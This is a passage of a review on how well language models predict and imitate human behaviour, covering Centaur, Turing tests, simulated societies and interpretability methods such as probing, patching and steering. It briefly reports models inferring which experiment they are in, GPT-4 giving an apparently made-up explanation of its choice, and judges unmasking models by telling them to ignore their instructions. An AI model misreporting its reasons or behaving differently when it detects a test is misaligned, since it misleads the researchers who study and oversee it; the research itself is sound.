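If base models already predict people fairly well and assistant training makes them worse at it, one remedy is to train a base model on human behaviour instead. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama 3.1 70B in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, and called the result Centaur. Their training data, Psych-101, was the forerunner of Psych-201 and contains more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. They added new parameters, equal in number to 0.15% of the original model's, and trained only those. They also counted only errors in predicting what participants did, so the model was not trained to write the experiments' instructions.

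Centaur predicted the behaviour of people outside its training data better than Llama did in every experiment, and better than psychologists' specialised models in all but one. On average, its error was equivalent to giving a participant's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models. It also did better than Llama on experiments outside its training data. One replaced the spaceships in a familiar task's story with magic carpets, and another used logic questions from a law school admission test, a type of problem that Psych-101 does not contain.

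The researchers also ran Centaur on its own, feeding its choices back to it. In a task where people decide when to try a less familiar option, it scored about as well as people did (54.1 points on average, against 52.8). In another task, it reproduced both the average behavior of the human sample and the spread. Some simulated players planned ahead, some repeated choices that had been rewarded, and others mixed the two, as people did.

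Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that Centaur is much better at predicting a person's next choice than at behaving like a person. A model can do the first well and fail at the second. For example, a person might choose the left of two slot machines 55 times, notice that it has stopped paying, and then choose the right one 45 times. A rule that always predicts a repeat of the person's previous choice would correctly predict 98 of the 99 choices after the first, missing only the switch. But if the same rule generated its own choices, it would never switch machines.

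They gave Centaur a task of this kind, in which the better option became the worse one after 50 rounds. Centaur predicted choices better than Llama, but it adapted less when it played alone, and in some runs it never switched options. However, the choices it was predicting came from a simple learning formula, so this test doesn't compare Centaur with people directly. Namazova and colleagues made that comparison when they repeated the task about trying less familiar options. Unlike people, Centaur didn't explore more when it had more rounds left. Its creators had reported human-like exploration on the same task, though they measured it differently. At the least, Centaur's success when playing alone depends on what one measures.

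Researchers at Zhejiang University, including Nai Ding, made a more basic objection. According to Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, they think Centaur overfitted, meaning that it learned quirks of its training data that don't carry over to new cases. *This AI knew answers but didn't understand questions* describes a test in which they replaced the description of a task with an instruction to choose option A. Centaur kept choosing the answers that were correct for the original task. Almost any human participant would have chosen A, so Centaur can't simulate people in every experiment that can be put into words, as its creators had claimed it could.

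Overfitting can't be the full explanation, though. An overfitted model should do badly on new experiments, but when Binz and colleagues later tested Centaur on Psych-201 tasks it hadn't trained on, it beat the model it came from by an average of 0.28 standard deviations, about twice the size of the decline caused by reasoning training. How well Centaur generalizes seems to depend on how closely the new task resembles a laboratory experiment. On SimBench, it scored only 8.54, while the ordinary assistant version of the same Llama model scored 16.56.

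Other critics tested whether Centaur has human limits. University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Bowers and his colleagues found its short-term memory and reaction times very different from people's. O'Grady (2025), in Science, mentions that Centaur recalled too many digits and responded with superhuman speed. Most people can repeat about seven digits. A language model can look back at the whole list, so it will forget as people do only if its training data lead it to.

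### Small changes in moral stories

Earlier work had found that GPT-3.5's moral judgements correlated almost perfectly with people's (0.95) across 464 short scenarios. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) took 30 of these scenarios and greatly altered their meaning by changing a few words in each, sometimes only a single letter. They asked 374 Americans and four models to rate how ethical each act was, from −4 to 4. Each person saw either the original scenarios or the reworded ones.

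| What the person did | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off an elder's beard to shame him | −2.94 | −3.90 |
| Cut off an elder's beard to shave him | 0.48 | −3.82 |
| Campaigned to free wrongly convicted prisoners | 2.60 | 3.86 |
| Campaigned to free rightly convicted prisoners | −1.35 | 3.81 |
| Took a shortcut in a marathon in order to win | −2.51 | −3.80 |
| Ran on the course in a marathon in order to win | 1.22 | −3.90 |

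On the original scenarios, every model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher. On the reworded ones, the correlations fell to between 0.46 and 0.64. Rewording changed people's ratings by an average of 2.20 points, compared with 1.25 for Centaur, 1.18 for Llama and 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini. Schröder and colleagues conclude that models generalise to text with similar wording, which may not have a similar meaning.

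The marathon answer is absurd, and it shows that a near-perfect correlation on published scenarios can mean very little. But a lack of drives doesn't explain the mistake, because a person can know that running a race is allowed without ever having wanted to win one. The mistake resembles the ones GPT-3.5 made with see-through bags, most of which newer models have learned to avoid. GPT-4o-mini was also a small, cheap model.

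People weren't careful readers either. They gave an average rating of 1.76, fairly ethical, to someone who helped a man in a wheelchair *into* a busy intersection, presumably because many of them stopped reading at "helped a man in a wheelchair". They also disagreed a great deal. Their ratings of the campaign for rightly convicted prisoners had a standard deviation of 2.93, higher than the roughly 2.58 expected if everyone had picked a whole number at random. The standard deviation of GPT-4o-mini's ten ratings was 0.07.

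### The money-request game

*Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024) used a game that models were unlikely to have memorised. Two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. If Maya asks for 20, Tom should ask for 19 and collect 39. If Maya expects that, she should ask for 18, and so on.

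In the original experiment, with 108 people, the typical choice was 17, three steps down from 20. Gao and colleagues ran eight models 1,000 times each in early 2024. The advanced models, except GPT-3.5, mostly chose 19 or 20, and no model's choices were spread out the way people's were. Asking in Chinese instead of English changed the results, as did telling a model to play as a rational player. Adding the details of real Americans didn't make the choices more varied or more human. Centaur's choices were varied but still didn't match people's.

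Gao and colleagues link such failures to the difference between human goals, which evolution shaped around survival, and a model's goal of predicting text. This is the argument from missing motives, but most of their evidence points to other causes. When they had the models explain their choices, the explanations from two of the Claude models wrongly gave the bonus to whoever asked for one shekel more. One of these models also explained its large request as fairness to its opponent, which sounds like an effect of post-training. GPT-4 explained its choice of 19 as a dislike of losses, yet its choice didn't change in a version of the game that fixed the possible loss in advance. That suggests the explanation was made up afterwards, although people's choices hardly changed in that version either.

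Gao and colleagues reproduced the human distribution only by fine-tuning GPT-4o on the choices and reasons of the people in the original experiment. They then found no statistically significant difference between the model's choices and people's, but they reasonably think it had only copied what it was shown. Models could recite the rules of a more famous game of the same type almost perfectly, but not the rules of this one, so their earlier success at the famous game may also have come from memory.

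### Where a mismatch comes from

A model's answers can differ from people's because it lacks their motives, because it has learned to be a good assistant, or because researchers asked it badly. Researchers can find out which by changing one of these and seeing whether the difference disappears.

Prompts are the easiest factor to change. Shapira and colleagues gave both models in each pair the same plain text, then gave both the chat format that assistants normally use. With each format, base models did better about five times as often as assistants. In two of the games, they also tried ten wordings, such as telling the models to be selfish or emotional, and base models did better in 959 of 1,003 comparisons. So bad prompts don't explain the difference between base models and assistants. They may well explain some of the results in the money-request game, where changing the language alone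 changed the answer. Gao and colleagues didn't compare assistants with their own base models, so their study can't separate the effects of prompts from those of post-training.

Fine-tuning a model on people's choices gives it more information about what people do but, as far as anyone knows, no fear of losing money. When this improves its predictions of new experiments, as it did for Centaur, its earlier predictions were worse because it lacked information or practice. A critic could reply that training on choices driven by fear gives a model something that works like fear. But that would mean models can acquire from data what critics say they lack.

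Base models and fine-tuned ones still don't match people. Missing motives might explain part of the gap, but so might weak models, too little text about Myanmar, or randomness in what people do. Errors concentrated where people's motives are strongest would support the argument from missing motives, but these tests are poorly suited to showing that pattern. According to Ziems and colleagues, 44% of the experiments in Psych-101 are about choosing the option with the highest reward, and deciding whether "bunkpunk" is a word involves no social drive. Survey respondents also have little to lose. Shopping logs, long conversations and groups of people who know each other come closer to the behaviour in dispute.

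### Prediction without psychology

Even a model that matched people perfectly might not work as people do. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism and would probably fit any sufficiently regular data, human or not. Centaur's creators did find that it correctly predicted 64% of people's choices in economic games, against 35% of an artificial player's. But they had trained it on data from people, so the difference reflects its training and doesn't show how it works. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that inferring a human-like mind from Centaur's human-like answers assumes that only the answers matter, and that this assumption needs to be defended.

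Both objections are sound arguments against the claim that Centaur explains the mind. They don't show that models can't reproduce behaviour, because that claim is about the answers models give. Namazova and colleagues compare Centaur with AlphaFold, which is extremely useful even though it predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) similarly proposes using models like Centaur to generate artificial data for trying out experiments before people take part in them.

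How a model produces its answers starts to matter when circumstances change. Namazova and colleagues tested this with a card-sorting test that Centaur hadn't trained on. The player has to work out from feedback whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning. Centaur made many more mistakes than people do. It often kept using the old rule after the rule had changed, and sometimes dropped the right one. A much simpler model, which psychologists had built to describe how people learn in this test, predicted people's choices better and played more like them.

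## Reproducing what people do over time and in groups

A model could match any single thing Tom does for Maya by knowing what people tend to do in that situation. To match everything he does in a week, it would have to keep track of his wish for her to think well of him, or of something that has the same effect. If the argument from missing motives is right, models should become worse substitutes for people as the stretch of behaviour gets longer. Groups should be even harder to reproduce, because each member reacts to the others' motives.

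### Online shopping

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?*, tested language models on records of 31,865 Amazon shopping sessions by 3,526 people. At each step, a model received the text of the current page and everything the shopper had already seen and done in that session. It then had to predict the shopper's next action: clicking on something, typing a search or closing the window. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the shopper's action exactly, including the words of any search.

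| Model | Next action right | Purchase score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | 11.86% | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 4.25% | 11.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on actions | 16.67% | 26.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on actions and reasons | 17.26% | 33.9 |

DeepSeek-R1 did best among the models given only instructions. The purchase score (F1) is high only if a model catches most purchases and raises few false alarms. About 14% of sessions ended in a purchase, so always predicting a purchase would score roughly 24, better than DeepSeek-R1.

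It is hard to say how bad 11.86% is, because Lu and colleagues don't estimate how predictable shoppers are. They point out that people click semi-randomly and make typos they might not repeat, and that the models couldn't see the product photos. The fine-tuned model correctly predicted about 17% of actions from the text, but the true limit may be much higher. Accuracy also depends heavily on the data. On a second set of sessions, from 51 shoppers, GPT-4.1 got 21.28% right and the fine-tuned Qwen got 35.14%.

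Models given only instructions bought too often and seldom closed the window. Lu and colleagues suspect that this is because developers train and test models on finishing tasks. Fine-tuning moved Qwen much closer to what shoppers do. For example, when one shopper searched for "tee conector" and noticed the typo, the fine-tuned Qwen correctly predicted a new search for "tee connector", while Claude predicted a click on a product.

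Claude wrote the reasons in the last row of the table, inventing a plausible motive for each action, such as looking for comfortable clothes with good reviews. Qwen then learned to write a reason before acting. This hardly improved its predictions of the next action, but it greatly improved its predictions of whether the session would end in a purchase. A lasting motive should matter most for that outcome, so guessing what the shopper wants may help even a model that has no motives of its own. But writing any extra text before acting might also have helped.

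Forgetting is unlikely to explain the errors, since the models' input included the whole session. But it included nothing about earlier sessions or why the person had come to the site.

### The next message in a conversation

In *Real or Robotic?*, Ivey, Kumar and colleagues (2024) had models play the human side of conversations with a chatbot. A model read a real user's first message and the chatbot's answer, then wrote the user's next message or indicated that the user would have left. The researchers built 100,000 pairs of real and simulated dialogues and compared the messages on 21 measures, including length, punctuation, politeness and topic.

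The resemblance was weak for all nine models in the main experiment, and weakest for sentence structure. The wording of the prompt mattered more than the choice of model. Models were better at imitating users who already wrote somewhat like a model, which suggests that they can imitate only a narrow range of people.

But twelve people who tried the same task did no better than the models on vocabulary, meaning or style. Much of the poor match therefore comes from the difficulty of predicting a stranger's next message from two earlier ones. People did better than the models on sentence structure and on recognizing when a conversation was over. The models continued it 87% to 99% of the time, and all nine did worse than chance at predicting which users would leave.

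### Passing for a person

These results seem to conflict with the best-known test of imitation. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed that a judge exchange written messages with a person and a machine and try to tell which was which. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had judges chat with both at once for up to five minutes. They told some of the models to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

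| Machine | How often judges took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with the character | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with the character | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without it | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without it | 36% |
| Eliza, the 1960s chatbot | 23% |

Even when Jones and Bergen extended the conversation to fifteen minutes, judges chose GPT-5 over the real person 59% of the time and Llama 56% of the time, according to Dolan (2026) in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*.

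Judges mostly made small talk, and they justified their choices much more often by style or the flow of conversation than by knowledge or reasoning. Asking about human experiences was one of the least effective strategies. Models are trained on a great deal of writing about falling in love, so asking about it probably won't expose a lack of feeling. Judges did best when they typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its instructions.

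The character matters because all the models had already been told to convince a judge. GPT-4.5 could write like a shy young person but evidently didn't infer that this would be convincing. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* quotes Bergen drawing much the same distinction. Choosing the character required some insight into judges, which the researchers supplied after trying five prompts on seven models.

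Both sets of results can be true because the tests used different standards. A judge in a Turing test will accept anything that some person might have written, whereas Ivey and colleagues compared each message with what one particular person did write. If Tom could plausibly answer Maya in a hundred ways, a model could pass the Turing test with any of those answers and still fail to match the one he wrote.

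Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Turing Test*, used ten years of a volunteer's private messages to build several imitations of that person from a small model. Five strangers, who had read a short profile of the volunteer, and seven friends then ranked the imitations' answers alongside the real ones by how much they sounded like the volunteer. The strangers ranked one of the imitations above the real answers, while the friends most often put the real answers first.

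A newer system may do better with friends. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, built it from ten years of one author's messages. Friends and colleagues chatted with the author and the system about problems such as getting a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, and picked the real author in 13 of 20 rounds. When the system competed against friends who were also pretending to be the author, it won 7 of 10. Neither result differs reliably from guessing. The rules also discouraged personal questions, the obvious way to catch an impostor.

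### How people change their minds

Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) studied a very short sequence in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. They asked 391 people in Britain for their opinions on universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs, using a five-point agreement scale. For each topic, participants read three Reddit comments, gave their opinion again and ranked the comments by how convincing they were. Six models then simulated each participant individually.

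Given a participant's real starting opinion, five of the six models predicted final opinions with no systematic lean in either direction. Their typical error for an individual was still between about 0.6 and 0.8 points, and they predicted extreme views for too few people. Most of their accuracy comes from the starting opinion. Three comments seldom change anyone's opinion much, so predicting no change at all would probably be fairly accurate too.

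The models did not reproduce how people's opinions changed along the way. They changed their opinions more often than people did, but by smaller amounts. Their rankings of how convincing the comments were had almost no correlation with the participants' rankings (−0.04 to 0.02). Part of this failure was that the models did not reproduce the differences between people. Participants disagreed a great deal about which comments were convincing, whereas each model gave much the same ranking whoever it was playing.

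All six models also failed when they had to guess participants' starting opinions from their age, education, personality and familiarity with the topic. Such facts reveal little about any one person's opinions, but a model could still have matched the overall mix. These models produced too few strong opinions. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) also found that models misjudge the initial mix.

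Pohl and colleagues warn that errors may build up in longer simulations, because each round starts from the opinions the previous round produced. They found no general harm from post-training in the one model family where they could check each stage. Other researchers, however, measured losses from post-training in psychology experiments and games.

### Simulated societies

Researchers also put many copies of a model together to see whether rumours, friendships or political camps form. A discussion among models can look fairly real. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants identified the real group discussion only 61% of the time. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people who joined group chats with both humans and AIs did somewhat better, but still only 72% of their judgements were correct, even though the AIs' messages were more than three times as long as people's.

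Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The PIMMUR Principles*, examined 42 studies of simulated societies and could assess 34. They checked each against six rules:

- The simulated people should differ from one another.
- They should respond to each other, and not just to a summary from the researcher.
- They should remember what has happened.
- The instructions shouldn't dictate the result.
- The models shouldn't be able to tell which experiment they are in.
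- Researchers should compare the outcome with data from real people.

Zhou and colleagues report that 90.7% of the studies broke at least one rule, and only three kept all six. They also showed the studies' instructions to five leading models from 2024 and 2025, which identified the purpose of the experiment in 47.6% of cases. A model that can identify an experiment when asked may not think of it while taking part. But in one simulation of friendship and enmity, the models mentioned the relevant theory in their reasoning and then behaved as it predicts.

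That theory holds that groups of three tend towards stable patterns, such as two friends with a common enemy. In the original set-up, the models received a list of who liked whom, and 60.7% of the groups ended up stable. When Zhou and colleagues made the models infer the relationships from conversation instead, the figure fell to 34.4%. In a separate study of fake news, the original instructions told the models to favour information that fitted their existing beliefs. Without that instruction, the share that believed the news fell from 56% to 33%.

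These reruns show that the original studies were partly measuring obedience and textbook knowledge. Models could still behave like people, since a lower figure could be closer to the human one. In a simulation of how social networks grow, following the rules made the result more realistic. The models chose friends after talking to them, without being told who was popular, and the resulting network resembled Twitter data more closely than the original network did.

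### Choosing a leader

For *To Mask or to Mirror*, Qian, Tsai and colleagues (2025) collected matching data from real groups. In groups of four, 748 people discussed how to survive being lost at sea, said how willing they were to lead, and elected a leader. The leader's score on a survival task decided everyone's reward. Men and other participants did equally well on the task, but when names and avatars were visible, 65% of the groups chose a man. On average, the leader scored 14.5% below the group's best member.

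The researchers then gave models the participants' backgrounds and the transcript of the real discussion, and had them vote for a leader. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the same leader as the human group 46% of the time. Picking a member at random would give 25%, and picking one of the two men at random about 32%, so a preference for men alone would not explain the result. Without the background information, the match with human choices disappeared.

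Claude Haiku 3.5 matched people's choices poorly. It seemed to elect better leaders, who scored only 2% below the best member of their simulated group, but it also had far more good leaders to choose from. In 93% of Claude's groups, a man and someone who wasn't a man tied for the best score, compared with 36% of the human groups.

Qian and colleagues kept models out of the discussion because, in early trials, models' conversations developed differently from human ones. The experiment therefore tests whether models can judge a group from outside, which is much easier than being a member of one.

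### When people do nothing

Shoppers often close the window, chatbot users often stop replying, and people who read an argument often keep their opinion. Models imitating them were too ready to do something instead. This could be because models lack human motives. People leave because they are bored or have somewhere better to be, and they may hold on to an opinion because giving it up is uncomfortable.

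But fine-tuning brought Qwen much closer to the way shoppers quit, so a model can learn to quit more like people from records of their behaviour, without anyone building in boredom. Post-training is also a plausible cause of the original gap, since it rewards assistants for completing tasks. Pohl and colleagues suggest that a model may change its opinion just because the prompt mentions that it can, though they didn't test this.

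Other failures come from knowing too little about the person. Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2026), in *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, trained a small model on replies by very active users of X. In English, the correlation between the sentiment of its replies and that of the real ones rose from 0.39 to 0.59. In German, where the researchers had collected about a hundredth as many replies, it reached only 0.25. But more information isn't always enough. Wellyanto and colleagues cite work in which models had over 500 of a person's survey answers, yet their predictions of that person's other responses correlated with the real ones at only 0.20 on average.

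The evidence that best fits the argument from missing motives comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they stuck poorly to their stated characters, and did so less the more they interacted, whereas people tend to specialise. They also rarely escalated quarrels and usually dropped out of them. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) found that the agents returned each other's attention much less than people do. People who want to be liked, or who feel slighted, would probably behave differently in all three respects.

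These results may also have simpler explanations. An agent may lose its character because newer text buries the description, and it may avoid quarrels because post-training taught it to be polite. *MoltNet* also found that agents posted more after receiving many upvotes, as one would expect of someone who enjoys approval. None of these studies gave a model full notes and let it act as one person for weeks, so they can't separate poor memory from missing motives. The shopping study comes closest, but it corrected the model's record after every click, so if the model lost track of what the shopper wanted, its wrong clicks did not carry over into later steps.

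## Evidence from inside the models

A model that keeps track of what Mary knows can give the same answer as one that has learned how such stories usually end. Behavioural tests can distinguish the two only slowly, one altered story at a time. But researchers can also examine the calculation that led to a language model's answer. They can record every number in it and change any of them, which nobody can do with a person's brain.

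When a model processes a text, it gives each token a list of thousands of numbers and recalculates the list in a series of steps called layers. Within these layers, units called attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the numbers at the last word of Maya's message can carry information about the quarrel an hour before. A pattern of activity is some combination of these numbers. It counts as an internal representation only if it stands for something and the model uses it to compute its output. Showing that the model uses a pattern is much harder than finding the pattern.

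### Reading, swapping and adding activity

Researchers can use a method called probing to test whether a model registers that Maya is hurt. They might collect several hundred messages, half of them from people who were hurt, and record the model's internal activity at the end of each one. They would then train a simple formula to tell the two groups apart from that activity alone. If the formula also works on new messages, the activity contains information that separates hurt people from others.

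That information might be about short sentences rather than hurt, and the model might not use it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of activity that predicts when a model will refuse a request. Something else about the request, detected by an earlier part of the model, may cause both the activity and the refusal. In that case, changing the activity would not change the refusal.

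Patching tests whether a model uses particular information in its internal activity. Researchers run the model on two texts, copy the activity at one point in one run into the same point in the other, and let that run continue. If Tom asks for advice and the swap changes the model's answer from "take her at her word" to "call her", the activity at that point affects the advice. Ablation is a cruder version in which researchers set part of the activity to zero and see what the model can no longer do.

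Steering adds a pattern instead of swapping one. The usual recipe subtracts one average from another:

v = average activity for hurt messages − average activity for other messages

While the model processes a new text, researchers change its activity from h to h + αv, where v is the pattern and α sets the strength. A negative α pushes the model away from the pattern.

Patching and steering show causation because researchers change one thing and observe the result, while probing alone shows only a correlation. Joshi and colleagues mention work in which a probe detected a concept accurately, but steering with the same pattern did not reliably change the model's behavior.

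Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, warn that even successful steering may affect several things at once, or produce the expected behaviour by a route the model doesn't normally take. They treat it as evidence of causal influence, not as an explanation of how the behaviour comes about. In an experiment in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), three raters who didn't know which texts had been steered all agreed that steering between joy and anger had changed the tone as intended. But the joyful texts stayed fluent, while the angry ones became garbled swearing. Anger rarely makes people's writing ungrammatical, so the steering probably damaged something else as well.

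### Looking back for a belief

Early work on beliefs relied on probes. In a 2024 study that *Agentic Large Language Models* describes, researchers gave false-belief stories to two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. From the activity of attention heads, they could read what the character believed and, separately, what was really the case. The probes also worked on tasks they hadn't been trained on, which *Agentic Large Language Models* takes as a sign that the representations matter for behaviour. But a probe shows only that information can be read from a model, not that the model uses it. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) mention better evidence in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*: changing these patterns substantially changed the models' performance.

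Prakash and colleagues studied how a model works out what the characters in a story believe. In their stories, two characters work in a busy restaurant, and each fills an opaque container. For example, Bob might fill a bottle with beer, and then Carla might fill a cup with coffee. If the researchers ask what Carla believes the cup contains, the model answers "coffee". If they ask what Bob believes it contains, the model should answer "unknown", because the story doesn't say that he saw Carla fill it.

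The model seems to find the answer much as a cloakroom attendant finds a coat. One half of a numbered ticket stays with the coat and the owner keeps the other, so nobody has to remember whose coat is where. The steps are these:

1. The model labels characters, containers and drinks by the order in which they appear. Bob is character 1 and Carla is character 2, the bottle is container 1 and the cup is container 2, and so on.
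2. It copies the labels for the character and the container to the place where the drink appears. The activity at "coffee" now includes "character 2" and "container 2" alongside the drink's own label, "drink 2".
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model copies their labels to the end of the text, where it has to produce an answer. Attention then looks back for the place with matching labels and brings forward "drink 2".
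4. The model looks back again, this time for the place labelled "drink 2", and brings forward the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call this a lookback mechanism. They tested it by patching, with pairs of stories like these:

| Story | Mentioned first | Mentioned second | Carla's cup contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Bob, bottle, beer | Carla, cup, coffee | Coffee (drink 2) |
| Reordered, with new drinks | Carla, cup, tea | Bob, bottle, water | Tea (drink 1) |

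Researchers copied the model's activity at the end of the text from its run on the reordered story into its run on the original story. When they did this late in the calculation, after layer 56, the model output "tea". The model had already retrieved the word by then, so the copied activity contained it.

When the researchers made the same swap earlier, between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer". Neither run had given that answer on its own, and the reordered story didn't contain beer. The lookback account explains this result. At that stage the activity holds the label "drink 1" and not yet a word, and drink 1 in the original story is beer. If the model had been carrying the answer forward as a word, the swap would have produced "tea". If the swap had only disrupted the model, there would be no reason to expect "beer" so consistently. This is strong evidence for the mechanism, because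 the theory predicted a specific and odd mistake.

Another lookback handles who can see whom. When the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the model attaches a label to that sentence and uses it later to attribute Carla's knowledge to Bob. Prakash and colleagues took activity from a story in which one character could see the other and copied it into a story in which he couldn't. The model's answer changed from "unknown" to the drink. In a range of middle layers, copying the activity for only the sentence about seeing or only the question had no effect, but copying both changed the answer. This is what one would expect if the two places hold labels that must match, since replacing only one would create a mismatch.

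The layer numbers come from Llama-3-70B, and the researchers found the same mechanism in the much larger Llama-3.1-405B and the smaller Qwen2.5-14B. Each experiment used 80 cases that the model had answered correctly, so the results describe what happens when the model succeeds and give little evidence about why it fails. The researchers also found the mechanism in another published set of stories, but most of the evidence comes from one template with two characters and two containers. The researchers instructed the model to answer "unknown" when a character was unaware of something, and the stories stated outright who could see whom. The characters' only goal was to complete an order.

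Much of this mechanism isn't specific to minds either. A model could use the same labels to remember which drawer holds the scissors, and the idea of ordering labels came from research on how models keep track of things generally. The part that handles seeing comes closest to theory of mind, because it connects what a character saw with what that character knows. The study used only two characters, which was too few to establish exactly what information this part brings forward.

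### Belief and reality

In a false-belief task, the model also has to keep what a character thinks separate from what is true. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave models sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They found two parts to the process: a "slot" that holds a colour, and a "router" that acts when the model reaches the question and determines whether it answers with Anna's colour or the real one.

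When the researchers changed the part of the model's activity that controlled its answers about Anna's belief, its answers about reality changed nearly as much. That part of the activity represents a colour without marking whether it is the colour Anna believes or the real one.

The router does the opposite. Given "The cup is" after those two sentences, the model usually continues with "red". When Steele and colleagues inserted the router's activity from a text about someone's belief concerning a different object in a different colour, such as a green plate, the model answered "blue". It never answered with the colour from the other text, so the swap had transferred the instruction to report the belief but not the belief's content. When they removed this activity from a model called OLMo-2-7B, its accuracy on Anna's belief fell from 96% to zero. Removing a random piece of the same size made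 hardly any difference.

Steele and colleagues also ran a probe that shows why interventions are needed. In one version of Qwen, the probe classified the colour as a belief or a fact with perfect accuracy from the activity at the colour word. But the part of that activity that controls the answer doesn't depend on this distinction, so a researcher who used only the probe would have wrongly concluded that the model keeps the two apart at that point.

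The models also treated beliefs stated in the text differently from beliefs they had to infer. In some stories, Anna and Ben each paint the cup and Carol sees only one of them do it. Changing which painter she saw changed the answer about her belief in 99% of cases for Qwen2.5-7B. When the text stated her belief, adding a remark about what she could see changed nothing. Both kinds of belief still ended up in largely the same slot. The researchers varied the order of the sentences, so a model that had only learned to repeat the last colour mentioned would fail. The smallest models they tested did fail, or succeeded unreliably.

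This work is careful but narrow. The models that Steele and colleagues looked inside had 7 or 14 billion parameters, every answer in the main experiments was a colour, and no question asked what anyone would do. In a companion paper, they report that the same slot and router also handle fiction, other times and things that might have happened. So these models may have no special machinery for minds. They may treat Anna's belief as one more version of events to keep apart from the real one, like the plot of a film. For all anyone knows, children start out in a similar way, but someone who understands beliefs also knows that Anna will act on hers.

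### Separate heads for facts and for other people's beliefs

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, studied the same problem by switching off parts of a model. An AI system they had built, also called Mechanist, designed and ran the experiments. In their example, a model has learned that the 2026 World Cup final takes place in New Jersey and then gets a prompt saying that James believes it is in Los Angeles. Some models wrongly answer Los Angeles when asked where the final is, and some wrongly answer New Jersey when asked where James believes it is.

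In Pythia-1B, a small model, one attention head mattered most for reporting James's belief. Setting it to zero cut accuracy on questions about his belief from 86% to 34%, while accuracy on the facts stayed at 71%. Setting three other heads to zero cut accuracy on the facts from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on James's belief to 100%. The model's general ability to predict text barely changed in either case, and switching off random heads had little effect. The researchers found similar heads in the larger Pythia-2.8B and in OLMo, a separate family of models.

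Wang and colleagues call these heads "attributed-belief" and "personal-belief" heads. The name "personal belief" overstates the finding, which is only that the model keeps giving a fact it learned in training after reading that someone disagrees. Both kinds of head also have a simpler possible explanation. Los Angeles is the only place mentioned in the example, so a model can get James's belief right by copying it. One head may help the model copy from the text, while the others help it suppress copying and recall what it learned in training. That would explain why answers about James became perfect once the heads for facts were turned off. Steele and colleagues avoided this problem by putting two colours in every text that compared belief with reality.

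Pythia's developers saved copies of the model throughout its training, so the researchers could see when each ability appeared. The model could report other people's beliefs by step 2,000 of 143,000. Its ability to still state a fact correctly after reading a contrary belief grew more slowly. Children develop these abilities in roughly the reverse order, since three-year-olds tend to answer with what they know to be true when asked what someone else believes. The model's order makes sense if copying is easier for a language model than recalling a fact.

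Amplifying the right heads for each question also improved Pythia-1B's answers by a net 8.8 percentage points, compared with 3.1 for a hint in the prompt, so the heads affect the answers, whatever they should be called.

These findings may also help explain why models in the story tests correctly said that Mary was unaware of the mould but often mispredicted what she would do. In the experiments by Prakash and colleagues, the model retrieves a belief when asked what a named character believes. A question about what Mary will do next doesn't mention her beliefs, so it may not trigger the same retrieval. Nobody seems to have tested this by looking inside a model as it makes the mistake.

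None of these studies look for desires either, which Tom also has to infer from Maya's message. Researchers have shown how some models look up the contents of Carla's cup, but not how any model infers from "fine" that Maya wants Tom to stay.

### Emotion patterns in Claude

The most detailed work on feelings is Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers listed 171 words for emotions, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding", and had the model write short stories in which characters felt each one. They then fed the stories back into the model, recorded its activity, and found the pattern characteristic of each emotion, which they call an emotion vector.

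Similar emotions had similar patterns. This is a useful check but weak evidence of understanding. "Grief" and "sadness" occur in similar texts, so even a program that only counts which words appear together will place them close to each other.

Another result is harder to explain as a response to frightening words. In this test, a user writes that they have taken some Tylenol, a common painkiller, and asks for advice. The researchers varied only the dose and measured the model's activity just before it began its reply. As the dose rose to a life-threatening level, the "afraid" pattern became stronger and the "calm" pattern weaker. Since only the number changed, the model must have connected it with what that much of the drug does to someone. It is less certain that "afraid" is the best name for the pattern, since one that stood for danger would probably behave the same way.

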